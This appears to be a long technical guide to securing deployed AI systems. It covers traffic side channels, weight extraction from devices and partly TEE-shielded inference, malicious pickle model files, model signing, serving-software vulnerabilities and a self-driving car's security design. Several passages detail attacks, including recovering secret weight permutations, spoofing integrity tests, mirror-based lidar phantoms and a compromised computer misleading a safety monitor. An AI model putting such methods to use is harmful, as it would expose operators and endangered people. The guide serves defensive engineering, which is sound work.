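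Someone watching the network can also learn about encrypted chats without decrypting them. Chat services often send an answer a token at a time, and encryption usually preserves the length of each piece. If every packet has 100 bytes of overhead, packets of 103, 107 and 102 bytes contain tokens of three, seven and two letters. McDonald and Bar Or's Whisper Leak (2025) used packet sizes and timing to identify the topics of users' prompts. Padding every token to 16 bytes would hide the lengths in this example, and would add about 12% to the traffic if tokens averaged four letters. It wouldn't hide the number of tokens or the pauses between them. Whisper Leak also tested random padding, sending tokens in groups and adding dummy packets, and found that each helped but none gave complete protection.

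### Devices in an attacker's hands

The owner of a robot or car can hold a probe over its chip for hours at home without raising suspicion, which an outsider can't easily do in a guarded data centre. The owner can also open the case, choose the inputs and hold the processor at a constant speed. They can buy a second unit, load it with known weights and practise the attack on it. If every unit contains the same model, an attacker needs to extract it from only one.

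Metal shielding keeps attackers from picking up signals at a distance, according to Horvath and colleagues, but an owner can remove it. Tamper sensors can erase the device's keys when someone opens the case, but the sensors need power even when the device is off, and a false alarm could disable a working car. They also won't detect a probe that picks up signals from outside the case.

### Why reused noise exposes a partly shielded model

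Many small devices have a TEE that is too small or slow to run a whole language model. Some designs keep secrets and light work inside the TEE and leave the large multiplications to an untrusted GPU. One of them, TransLinkGuard, gives the GPU weights that it has rearranged in a secret order. Before the TEE sends data a to the GPU, it adds random noise m and rearranges the result to match. Leaving out the rearrangement, the GPU multiplies by the weights W and returns

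(a + m)W = aW + mW

The TEE subtracts mW to get the answer. If the TEE uses new noise each time, the data it sends to the GPU reveals nothing about a. But calculating mW for new noise takes as much computation as calculating aW, so using the GPU would save the TEE no work.

One shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors (lists of numbers) and their products with W in advance, then mix them in random proportions. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that this breaks the secrecy. Suppose there is only one stored vector, which the GPU sees after rearrangement as a multiple of (1, 2, 1). An attacker who controls the device feeds zeros to the TEE and sees pure noise, such as (3, 6, 3) and (5, 10, 5), which reveals the pattern. The attacker then sends (1, 0, 0) and sees (4, 8, 5). Subtracting 4 × (1, 2, 1) leaves (0,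 0, 1), so the secret order moves the first number to third place. Repeating this for each position reveals the whole order, which lets the attacker recover the weights.

With ten stored vectors, the attacker needs more algebra but can still filter out the noise completely. Saini and colleagues recovered the order for one layer of a model with eight billion weights in about six minutes, using 14,346 queries. A layer of a model with 405 billion weights took about 101 minutes. The attack time grew only in proportion to the number of stored vectors. Generating new noise for every request would prevent the attack, but it made the system 37 to 55 times slower. In one test, the first word took 187 seconds to arrive instead of 3.6.

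The same weakness defeats Soter, a system that checks whether the GPU is returning correct results. Soter mixes test inputs with known answers into the real data, but builds them all from ten stored examples. An attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. In a safety-critical system this could be worse than theft, because the falsified results would pass the check.

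Saini and colleagues attacked simulated versions of these systems, not commercial products. Their version of TransLinkGuard used stored noise because using fresh noise was too slow. But the attack exploits a mathematical flaw, so it works even if the TEE itself is perfect. A designer should either run the whole model in a TEE that includes the GPU or assume that the device's owner can extract the weights.

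A full TEE doesn't remove side channels either. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) warns that other customers may still be able to observe a model's memory accesses, and that researchers haven't systematically studied several of these leaks inside TEEs.

### Masking, shuffling and their costs

Masking splits a secret into random parts. To hide a weight of 7, a chip could pick 200 at random and store 63 beside it, because 200 + 63 = 263, which wraps around to 7 in eight-bit arithmetic. The chip multiplies each part by the input separately, so neither calculation's power use depends on the 7. It has to do every multiplication twice and keep choosing new random numbers. Steps such as replacing negative values with zero are harder, because the chip has to find the sign of a total without combining the parts and exposing it.

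Shuffling does the same multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which part of a trace belongs to which weight. Earlier software versions failed because the division used to choose the order leaked it. In *Make Shuffling Great Again*, Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) replaced that division and tested the result on a Cortex-M4. A few hundred traces exposed a weight without shuffling, but with shuffling the attack recovered only the weight's sign, even after 50,000 traces. The layers and neurons remained visible, and an attacker can generally overcome shuffling by taking more measurements. The team didn't try the kind of attack that Fillo and colleagues later used, in which the attacker first studies the chip with known weights.

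A third approach is to add electrical noise. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (Das, Khan and colleagues, 2026) suggests generating it in a small reconfigurable area of the chip, which manufacturers could update after sale. The researchers rate the overhead as medium but haven't measured it.

| Defence | Cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated GPU | Up to seven times the price, for a job that needs a seventh of a GPU | Delays in the server's shared memory |
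| Clearing memory between customers | About 24 ms for an H100's 80 gigabytes | Leaks while a job is running |
| Separate prompt stores | 160 ms on a first request, in the example above | Answer lengths |
| Constant-time arithmetic | Little on accelerators whose circuits already take a fixed time | Power and radio signals |
| Constant answer times | Four times as long, if answers average 200 tokens and the service pads them to 800 | Power and radio signals |
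| Masking | 3.5 times the delay and 5.9 times the circuit area, in one design | Errors in the masking itself |
| Shuffling | 4–10% more time | Architecture; weights, given enough traces |

The figures for masking and shuffling are measurements that Puškáč and colleagues made or cite, and the shuffling figure comes from simple networks. The other figures are calculated from hardware specifications or assumed workloads. A lower-overhead form of masking exists, but other researchers later broke it by using heat to make the chip leak.

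### Choosing by the attacker's position

A sensible rule is to start with the closest position a realistic attacker can reach, and to remove what they can measure before trying to disguise it.

| The attacker can | Start with | Then consider |
|---|---|---|
| Watch network traffic | Padding and sending tokens in groups | Dummy packets |
| Send requests | Separate prompt stores | Limits on near-identical requests |
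| Run programs on the same server | A dedicated GPU, cleared memory, and no access to power sensors or performance counters | A dedicated server |
| Operate the server | A TEE that covers the whole model | Guarded buildings, since someone with an interposer can read memory traffic |
| Hold the device | Keeping the most valuable weights off it | Shuffling or masking, plus tamper sensors |

Restricting access to power sensors has almost no downside. *Energon* recommends letting only administrators read them, because a provider can't give each customer a separate version of the readings.

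A car has to store its driving model on board because it must work without a connection. Alpamayo-R1 responds in 99 milliseconds. If masking slowed it by the factor of 3.5 measured on that one design, the response would take about 347 milliseconds, and a car at 100 km/h would travel almost seven metres further before reacting. A 10% delay from shuffling would add less than 30 centimetres. The car maker should therefore prefer shuffling, and should design the car to stay safe even if someone eventually extracts the model and uses it to look for images that fool it.

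## Securing model files and serving software

An attacker who finds a flaw in the software around a model may need only one malicious file or a few network requests to exploit it, while an attack that measures a chip's power use takes equipment and patience. This exposure starts when someone copies the trained model to the machine that will run it.

The developer hands over a folder containing the weights, a configuration file that describes the network and, for a language model, a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works with. Some folders also contain Python code for unusual types of network.

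### Model files that run code

Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it. Ordinary model files use these instructions to rebuild arrays of weights, but an attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands. When someone loads the file, those commands run with that person's access. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, has hosted pickle models that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

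Data-only formats such as safetensors contain no instructions for the loader to execute, such as function calls. A safetensors file starts with a list of the arrays it contains, with their names, sizes and positions, and the rest is numbers. A bug in the loader could still be dangerous, but the loader is small enough to check thoroughly, and independent auditors have done so.

Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes older repositories, many of which keep a pickle copy beside a safer one. Major organisations, including NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI, still publish new pickle files, and the most popular one gets 7.2 million downloads a month.

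When loading a model file, PyTorch now calls only functions on a short approved list by default. This restriction also blocks some harmless models. In a sample of 1,426 repositories that offered models only in pickle format, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% had a model the restricted loader would reject. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models keep working.

Users can also scan a file before loading it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues, and people learn to ignore frequent false alarms. Three existing scanners also failed to read some malicious files with unusual packaging, so an operator should treat "could not scan" as a failed scan. Qin and colleagues' own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The team chose those 92 files,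 though, so the result is weak evidence of how the scanner would handle new attacks. It is safer to convert a pickle model to safetensors once, on an isolated machine, and deploy only the converted copy.

Storing weights in a data-only format doesn't help if the server runs Python code from the same folder. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, has a setting that should prevent this. Tenable's *CVE-2026-22807* reports that versions from 0.10.1 up to 0.14.0 ran some of that code at start-up without checking the setting. An attacker who could influence the model's folder or repository could exploit this without contacting the server.

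### Signing the whole folder

A signature has to cover all of a model's files together, not just the weights. Suppose a hospital's model classifies chest X-rays as 0 or 1, and its configuration file maps 0 to "normal" and 1 to "collapsed lung". Swapping those labels reverses every result, but the weights still match their hash.

Developers usually sign a model by listing every file and its hash in a manifest, then signing the manifest once. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open standard for such manifests that works with any model format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025.

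Before loading a model, the server should:

1. Check that the signer is on the operator's list of approved signers for that model.
2. Verify the signature on the manifest.
3. Hash each file it will use and compare the result with the manifest.
4. Refuse any file that the manifest doesn't list, such as an added Python script.
5. Load the same copy that it has just checked.

*Signing ML Artifacts*, which the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved in September 2025, recommends verifying a model after download and again just before loading it. A check at download would miss any later change to the file on disk. Even with the second check, an attacker who can write to a shared folder could swap a file between the check and the load. The server can prevent this by copying the files, before the second check, to storage that only the loading program can write to.

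The operator also needs a trustworthy copy of the signer's certificate. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the operator downloads it from the same catalogue service as the model. An intruder who took over that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate, and the signature check would still pass. The operator should instead obtain the certificate once, confirm it through a separate channel and keep a local copy.

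### Revoking a stolen key

Suppose a thief copies a developer's signing key on 10 March and the developer notices on 24 March. The thief's signatures are mathematically valid, so servers will accept them until notified that the developer has revoked the key.

If someone steals a developer's signing key, servers that reject everything signed with it will also reject good models signed before the theft. Servers can't rely on the date in a signature to tell which models are older, because the thief can write any date. If an independent log records each signature as the developer makes it, servers can accept the signatures logged before the theft. Without a log, the developer has to compare each old model with its training records and sign it again with a new key.

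CoSAI describes short-lived certificates as an emerging alternative. With Sigstore, a free signing service, developers log in to get a certificate that expires after about ten minutes, so a stolen key is soon useless. Someone who takes over a developer's account can still request new certificates, so the account needs strong protection too.

Servers also need a rule for when they can't fetch the latest revocations. A hospital's server could keep running the current model but not load a new one until the connection returns.

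### What a valid signature leaves open

CoSAI notes that a valid signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A signed model can still have a backdoor, and a signed pickle file can still run code. As with firmware, an old version with a known fault also passes the signature check, unless the operator's list specifies which versions to accept.

An insider could also alter the model between training and signing, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and adding another signature at publication.

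### Flaws at each layer of a serving system

Once the server has loaded the model, requests pass through several layers of software. The public interface receives each request, a scheduler groups requests into batches, and an inference framework runs the model. If the model is too large for one machine, worker programs on several machines split the work and exchange messages. These programs usually run in containers, which package a program with its libraries and separate it from others on the same machine. A driver passes their commands to the GPU.

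Researchers have found serious flaws in all six layers since the start of 2025.

| Layer | Example | Access needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | CVE-2025-23319 and related flaws in Triton | Network access, no login | Version 25.07 |
| Scheduler | Starvation of other users in vLLM | An ordinary user's access | No fixed version named |
| Inference framework | CVE-2026-22778 in vLLM | Network access, no login | Version 0.14.1 |
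| Messages between workers | ShadowMQ, in several projects | Ability to send messages to a worker | Differs by project |
| Container | CVE-2025-23266 in NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Ability to supply a container image | Version 1.17.8 |
| Driver | CVE-2025-23280 in NVIDIA's Linux driver | Ability to run a program on the machine | October 2025 update |

Triton is NVIDIA's open-source inference server. Its component for running Python models shares a private area of memory with a helper process. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the security company Wiz, explains that an oversized request could trigger an error message containing the name of that area. Triton also lets users name a memory area for their own inputs and outputs, and it didn't check that the area belonged to them. An attacker could use the leaked name to read and change the private memory, and potentially take over the server. They could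 then steal models, read users' data and alter the models' answers. Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the fix 81 days later.

Other teams found more flaws in Triton the same summer. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes two that could let a remote attacker crash the service. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes one that, combined with others, let an attacker run code as root.

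Schedulers can fail even when every request is valid. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIEF, a tool that sends overlapping requests, varies their timing and looks for crashes, delays and changed answers. The tool found 15 potential flaws in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, and the developers have confirmed ten.

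In one of the tests, eight clients normally waited about 12 milliseconds for the first token of an answer. A single attacker then sent the same valid request repeatedly for 47 minutes, one at a time. During the attack, only 16 of the clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no error, and service returned to normal when the attack stopped.

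Another flaw that GRIEF found, CVE-2026-7141, made a server reuse stale stored results from one user's request while answering another's. On maths problems, some victims received fluent but wrong answers. Three unrelated attack prompts produced exactly the same wrong answer, so the attacker couldn't choose it, but a wrong answer could still be harmful in a medical or industrial system.

Exploiting the vLLM image flaw took two steps. Operating systems load programs at random memory addresses to make it harder for attackers to target a particular piece of code. When vLLM received an invalid image, its error message revealed an address, which cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about eight, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The attacker could then exploit an overflow in the JPEG 2000 decoder to run code on the server. Red Hat's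 *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because the attacker doesn't need a login or any action by a user.

In *ShadowMQ*, the security company Oligo Security traces a flaw that spread as developers copied code between serving software projects, including those from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft. Workers accepted pickle messages over the network without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could reach a worker could run code on it. SGLang's developers noted at the top of one vulnerable file that they had adapted it from vLLM.

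The projects chose different fixes. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a data-only format. NVIDIA kept pickle but added an authentication tag that a sender can calculate only with a secret key. The tag blocks outsiders who lack the key, but an attacker who has taken over one worker may have it and be able to attack the rest. Meta's fix is therefore stronger, though workers that use JSON still need authentication to stop outsiders from sending false data. vLLM switched to a new engine by default. Oligo Security reported that SGLang's fixes were incomplete and that Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable.

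Wiz also discovered the container flaw. NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to GPUs, and it runs a privileged helper on the host while a container starts. The helper accepted settings from the container's image, and one of those settings could make it load an attacker's code. On a shared AI service, a customer allowed to supply an image could therefore take over the host and reach other customers' models and data.

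Containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, and a container that uses a GPU must be able to call the GPU driver inside that kernel. NVIDIA's driver had a flaw, CVE-2025-23280, that made it keep using memory after releasing it. The security company Quarkslab built an attack on the driver that let a program without special privileges read and write the kernel's memory. Customers who don't trust each other therefore need separate virtual machines or servers, not just separate containers.

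### From causes to a procedure

Most of these flaws come from a few kinds of mistakes, and an operator can limit the damage from the next flaw without knowing where it will be.

1. Keep management and worker ports off the internet. Only a gateway that checks each user's identity should be able to reach the model server. Oligo Security found thousands of exposed connections of the type that ShadowMQ used, some of which clearly belonged to AI servers in production.
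2. Authenticate and encrypt messages between workers, and use a data-only format for them.
3. Run the server from an account that can read the model but not change it. Never run it as root, and accept container images only from an approved source.
4. Block outgoing connections except to the few systems the server needs.
5. Give each service its own keys, with access only to its own data. Keep signing keys off serving machines altogether.
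6. Limit the work each request can create, including its size, running time and number of answers. A limit on the number of requests wouldn't have stopped Zhao and colleagues' attacker, who sent one at a time. Return brief error messages and keep the details in a private log, since error messages gave away the first clue in both the Triton and vLLM attacks.
7. Test each update on a copy of the system, and decide in advance what to do if it fails.

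### A hospital's image-reading server

Suppose a hospital uses Triton 25.06 to read 400 chest X-rays a day. The software moves patients with a suspected collapsed lung to the top of the radiologists' list. A supplier has opened the server to the internet for remote support. The server runs as root, has a password for the whole image archive and can connect to any address.

An attacker who finds the server can use the Triton flaws to copy the archive without logging in. If the archive contains 2 million images of 10 megabytes each, copying it takes about 44 hours at one gigabit per second. The attacker can also make the software report every collapsed lung as normal, so urgent patients wait behind routine ones.

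With the barriers in place, the Triton attack fails at the first step, because an outsider can't reach the server and the gateway forwards only images. But if the JPEG 2000 decoder has an undiscovered flaw, a crafted scan from an outside clinic could still make the server run the attacker's code. The hospital can't refuse JPEG 2000 files, because medical scanners often use that format.

The code now runs under an account with limited permissions. It can't replace the stored model, and the server's key gives access only to images waiting for analysis. The server can send only results, of up to 2 kilobytes each, to the records system. At 400 results a day, an attacker could smuggle out at most 0.8 megabytes of stolen data daily. A 10-megabyte X-ray would take 12.5 days, and a 500-megabyte model would take 625 days. The attacker would also need access to the records system to collect the data.

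These barriers don't stop the code from changing the results. The hospital could send the server test images with known diagnoses every hour. This would expose an attacker who altered every result, but probably not one who targeted a single patient. A radiologist therefore has to read every image, within a time limit that doesn't depend on the software.

### Testing updates and going back

The hospital should first test an update on a spare server with stored images. If the update changes one result in 200, a test with 1,000 images has a more than 99% chance of showing at least one difference.

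An operator should also test whether an update fixes the flaw. Version 0.14.0 of vLLM was meant to stop unapproved code from running when a model loads. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* reports that version 0.14.1 still ran such code for two families of models, even when the operator had explicitly forbidden it. An operator could have discovered this by loading a test model from each family whose code only writes a line to a log.

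The test server needs the same settings as the production server. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a vLLM security check that disappeared when Python ran in its optimised mode, so a test in normal mode would have missed the flaw. The developers fixed it in version 0.22.0.

Returning to the previous version after a bad update also brings back the old flaw. The hospital could run the old version only on images from its own scanners, or switch the server off and have radiologists work through the list without it. A manufacturer may have to reassess a medical device after changing its software, which is another reason to prepare a temporary way of working.

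### How much time is left to patch

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability has fallen to −7 days, meaning that attacks start on average a week before the patch comes out. The mean can be negative even if attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. For example, if they exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and three others ten days after theirs, the mean is −7.5 days. In that case, even immediate patching would be too late for the first flaw, and operators would have only ten days to patch the other three.

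Confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed serious flaws also rose from 71 cases in 2024 to 146 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. Most involved unsafe loading of data, bypassed logins or memory corruption, the same categories as ShadowMQ and the Triton and vLLM flaws. The article attributes part of the increase to AI and automation, but the count alone doesn't show how much came from them rather than from more attackers or better detection.

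Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes from statistics on disclosed and exploited flaws that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Kovacs (2026), covering the same analysis in *Google*, reports that the flaws AI finds are also more likely to let a remote attacker run code. That may partly reflect which targets people choose for these tools.

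A patch can help attackers, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. This used to take a skilled person's time. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that in November 2026 Google found an AI framework designed to analyse patches and generate exploits from them.

Attackers may not need the patch to find an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found one from a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public fix. This is a single case in open-source software, where anyone can search the code. But vLLM, SGLang and Triton are also open source, so a rumour about the Triton flaw during the 81 days before its fix might have been enough for attackers to find an exploit.

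Operators should therefore plan separately for limiting access and for installing the update. The hospital can stop accepting outside images within minutes of a warning, then take several days to test the new version. If it cannot restrict access to the server, it must either install an untested update or leave a known flaw open.

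## Designing a safety-critical AI system for security, step by step

A car travelling at 100 km/h can't simply switch off the computer that watches the road, the way a hospital can switch off a suspect image-reading server and let radiologists work without it. The car's designers therefore have to decide in advance what it will do when that computer fails or someone attacks it. But Feng and colleagues write that companies building robots and autonomous vehicles concentrate on accuracy and cost, and often treat security as an afterthought.

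For cars, the usual method for planning security from the start is ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard published in 2021. According to iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, the standard assesses risk by how feasible an attack is and how much harm it would do, and it doesn't prescribe particular technologies. Designers therefore have to work out which protections the car needs.

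Suppose a company is designing a car that drives itself on motorways. The driver may look away but must take over within ten seconds of a warning. The car's main computer runs a model that checks 30 camera images a second for obstacles and can trigger the brakes. The model's weights take up 200 megabytes. The car also has lidar and radar. In the first draft of the design, the entertainment system runs on the main computer too.

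### From assets to risks

The analysis starts by identifying the assets and the security property each one needs. The weights, the camera images and the braking decision need integrity, and processor time must stay available.

The team next writes damage scenarios, which describe the harm but not how someone could cause it. In one, the car hits a stationary lorry that the model missed. People could die, so the team rates the impact "severe", the highest of the standard's four levels. In another, the car brakes hard for no reason and the car behind runs into it. The team expects serious injuries but few deaths, and rates this "major", one level lower.

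A threat scenario describes which asset fails and how, and an attack path lists the steps an attacker would take to cause that failure. The standard includes an example scale for scoring each path, which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) sets out in full. The team gives points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attacker needs. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

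For example, an owner might use electromagnetic pulses to make the computer skip its signature check and accept an unofficial model. Following a published method takes about a week (1 point), expert skill (6) and specialised equipment (4). Public knowledge and unlimited access to one's own car each score 0. The total is 11, so feasibility is high. High feasibility and severe impact give the maximum risk value of 5.

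| Threat | Attack path | Impact | Time + expertise + knowledge + access + equipment | Risk | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered model update | Owner disrupts the signature check | Severe: missed obstacle | 1 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 11, high | 5 | One skipped check must not be enough to run a false model |
| Corrupted weights | Hacked entertainment app flips bits in shared memory | Severe: missed obstacle | 1 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 11, high | 5 | Other programs must not reach the model's memory; a wrong model must not prevent braking |
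| Stalled processor | The same app overloads the computer | Severe: missed obstacle | 1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 8, high | 5 | Something else must be able to brake |
| Misleading sensor input | Roadside mirrors create a phantom car | Major: needless hard braking | 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5, high | 4 | One deceived sensor must not cause hard braking at speed |

These ratings are illustrative, and small changes in the assumptions can change them a lot. If the team assumed that corrupting the weights would take six months instead of a week, the total would rise from 11 to 27 and the risk would fall from 5 to 2, without any change to the car. Breier and Hou therefore propose giving a design no credit for resisting a hardware attack until there is evidence that it does, and the table follows that rule.

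They also found that two of the standard's three example methods rate every attack that needs physical access as very low. Both methods give an open debug port that exposes a fleet-wide key the same rating as a key inside a tested secure chip. A company using either method would probably take no action on the first row. Breier and Hou didn't design their method for sensor attacks, so the last row is the roughest estimate.

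Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, combine this analysis with the hazard ratings of ISO 26262. They rate a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road as a high risk. But they rate delayed output from the vision system as a low risk and accept it with monitoring, because they consider it an "internal issue". That rating is hard to justify for this car, because an outsider could cause the delay through the entertainment system.

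### An independent monitor

Three of the four threats could make the model miss an obstacle, so the car needs another way to trigger the brakes. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a suitable monitor. It runs on a small separate computer with its own lidar, mounted low at the front, and can brake without the main computer's permission. It doesn't use a neural network to decide. It takes the path that the main computer plans to follow, calculates the strip of road that the car's body will pass over, and looks for solid objects there. The strip has to be at least as long as

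v × t + v² / (2a) + margin

where v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration.

The shape of the strip matters too. Pan and colleagues simulated a car approaching an obstacle at the outer edge of its path, at up to 30 km/h and on bends of various radii. With a simple parallelogram, the monitor detected the obstacle every time, but too late to avoid a collision in 36.1% of trials. With a strip traced from the car's two rear corners, it missed the obstacle in 57.7% of trials. With their own design, which follows all four corners, it detected every obstacle and prevented every collision. Every trial included an obstacle in the car's way, so the test doesn't show how often the monitor would brake unnecessarily.

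The monitor scans ten times a second. To avoid reacting to a single odd reading, it brakes for a newly detected object only after two consecutive scans, unless the object is wide and very close, in which case it brakes immediately. For an object it is already tracking, it waits for three urgent scans.

The monitor's main weakness is that it relies on the planned path reported by the main computer. A compromised main computer could report a straight path while steering left, and the monitor would watch the wrong piece of road. The monitor could compare the reported path with the steering angle and wheel speeds, and use its own estimate of the path if they disagree. It also needs its own power supply and signing key, so that the two systems don't fail together.

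Letting either system brake reduces missed obstacles but increases needless stops. If the model misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 100, both miss 1 in 100,000, as long as their failures are independent. If the model brakes needlessly once in 10,000 hours and the monitor once in 5,000, the car brakes needlessly three times in 10,000 hours. The monitor should therefore brake only when waiting would make a collision hard to avoid.

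### Checking the sensors against each other

An attacker can deceive a monitor that relies on one lidar by fooling the lidar. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues placed mirrors costing about $60 beside a turn. A test car's laser pulses bounced off the mirrors onto its own side and back, so the lidar recorded an object where there was nothing. With six mirrors, the driving software labelled the phantom a vehicle with 74% confidence, and the car, travelling at 8 km/h, stopped for it. In another test, mirrors hid a traffic cone by deflecting the laser pulses towards the ground.

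A mirror's phantom can last for many scans, so waiting for two or three wouldn't help much. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for physical signs of a reflection. A phantom always appears behind a flat surface that the laser couldn't have passed through, and it looks unusually dark because the mirror reflected the light twice. On nine recordings of the mirror attack, the program removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of all other points. It averages 59 milliseconds per scan.

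The two teams share three members, and the defence hasn't been tested on recordings of anyone else's attack. It also doesn't cover hidden objects or curved mirrors. The defence takes a few scans to confirm points in the direction of a suspected mirror, and in three scans a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h would move 8 metres closer to a real obstacle.

A camera or radar can be used to check the lidar, since the mirror's phantom exists only in the lidar data. Researchers have rarely tested how well such comparisons work against attacks. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers and found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been evaluated against a system that combines sensors. Many of the other 55 might fail on a real car. But a second sensor doesn't guarantee protection. One team built an object that deceives both camera and lidar, and another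 altered only the lidar data in a way that dominated the combined result.

The car also needs a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree. If only one sensor reports a distant obstacle, the car should slow down gently rather than ignore the report, because that sensor may be the only one an attacker hasn't spoofed. It should brake hard only if a second sensor also detects the obstacle or the obstacle is too close to wait for confirmation. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 9 metres while waiting ten camera frames for a second sensor.

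Attackers could still exploit the exception for close objects. In one of Yahia and colleagues' set-ups, the phantom appeared only when the car was a few metres from the mirrors. At parking speed, it is reasonable to accept a needless stop rather than risk hitting a pedestrian.

### Separating functions and closing easy routes

The second and third attacks in the table start in the entertainment system, which doesn't need to share a processor or memory with the braking model. Moving the entertainment system to its own chip removes both paths. If a separate chip costs too much, the company can reserve memory and processor time that only the braking model can use.

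The monitor also has to detect when the model stalls, so each result should carry the number and time of the camera frame it came from. A regular "still running" signal isn't enough, because another program could keep sending it while the model is stuck on an old image. The frame times also expose an attacker who delays one sensor's data so that it no longer matches the others.

Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven used a debug, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic calculation. One of the seven, described in *Three Glitches to Rule One Car* (Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, 2025), compromised all three subsystems of an electric car's computer. An attacker who can read a key through an open debug port doesn't need to measure the chip's power use to find it, so the company should lock its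 debug ports, and test the locks, before it pays for a laboratory study of power leaks.

Locked ports don't protect the update process. Pozzobon et al. (2023) used electromagnetic pulses to run their own code on control units from Volkswagen and BMW, without modifying the hardware. Randomly chosen pulse settings succeeded in a reasonable time. They concluded that the industry's general process for secure updates needs revising.

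In this car, the main computer should check a new model's signature on arrival and at every start. The monitor's chip should separately compare the model's hash with the approved one before allowing automatic driving. An attacker would then have to defeat checks on two chips every time the car starts. Running two processor cores in lockstep isn't a substitute for using two chips, because researchers have induced faults in lockstep chips certified to ASIL D.

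Each car should also have its own secret keys. An owner who extracts one can then attack only that car.

### How quickly each protection works

Checking the weights at start-up doesn't protect them while the car is moving. If the computer can hash 2 gigabytes per second, checking all 200 megabytes takes 100 milliseconds, or three camera frames at 30 frames per second. To avoid delaying the model that long, the computer could check 2 megabytes during each frame, which takes 1 millisecond. A full check then takes 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 93 metres.

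If a weight changes just after the computer has checked it, the car can therefore travel 93 metres before the error is detected. The car can stop in about 51 metres once it is braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, so it could hit an obstacle well before the check finds the error. Hashing for 10 milliseconds per frame would cut the 93 metres to 9, but would take up almost a third of each frame.

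The car therefore needs faster protections alongside the hash:

| Protection | Longest time to react | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Acts as the weight is read | Almost none |
| Check of each matrix multiplication | One frame, 33 ms | 0.9 m |
| Alarm after two missing results | 67 ms | 1.9 m |
| Independent monitor, three scans | 300 ms | 8.3 m |
| Full hash, spread over 100 frames | 3.3 s | 93 m |

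Error-correcting memory and matrix checks miss some errors. The monitor doesn't inspect the weights, but it can prevent a crash whatever caused the model's mistake. The hash is slow but worth running because it catches any change, however small, that lasts until the next check.

### A defined degraded mode

When one of these checks fails, the car should switch to a limited way of driving that the designers have already tested. How limited depends on what the remaining parts can do. Suppose the monitor's lidar reliably detects obstacles 40 metres away, the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, and a wet road allows a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. At 16 metres per second, the car needs

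16 × 0.5 + 16² / (2 × 4) = 8 + 32 = 40 metres

to stop. With no safety margin, the top speed under the monitor alone is therefore 16 metres per second, or about 58 km/h. Pan and colleagues tested their braking rule only up to 30 km/h, so the company would need its own tests at the higher speed.

| What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|
| One sensor disagrees with the others | Slows down and leaves a larger gap |
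| The model is late or fails a check | Relies on the monitor, slows to 58 km/h or less, warns the driver and reloads the model |
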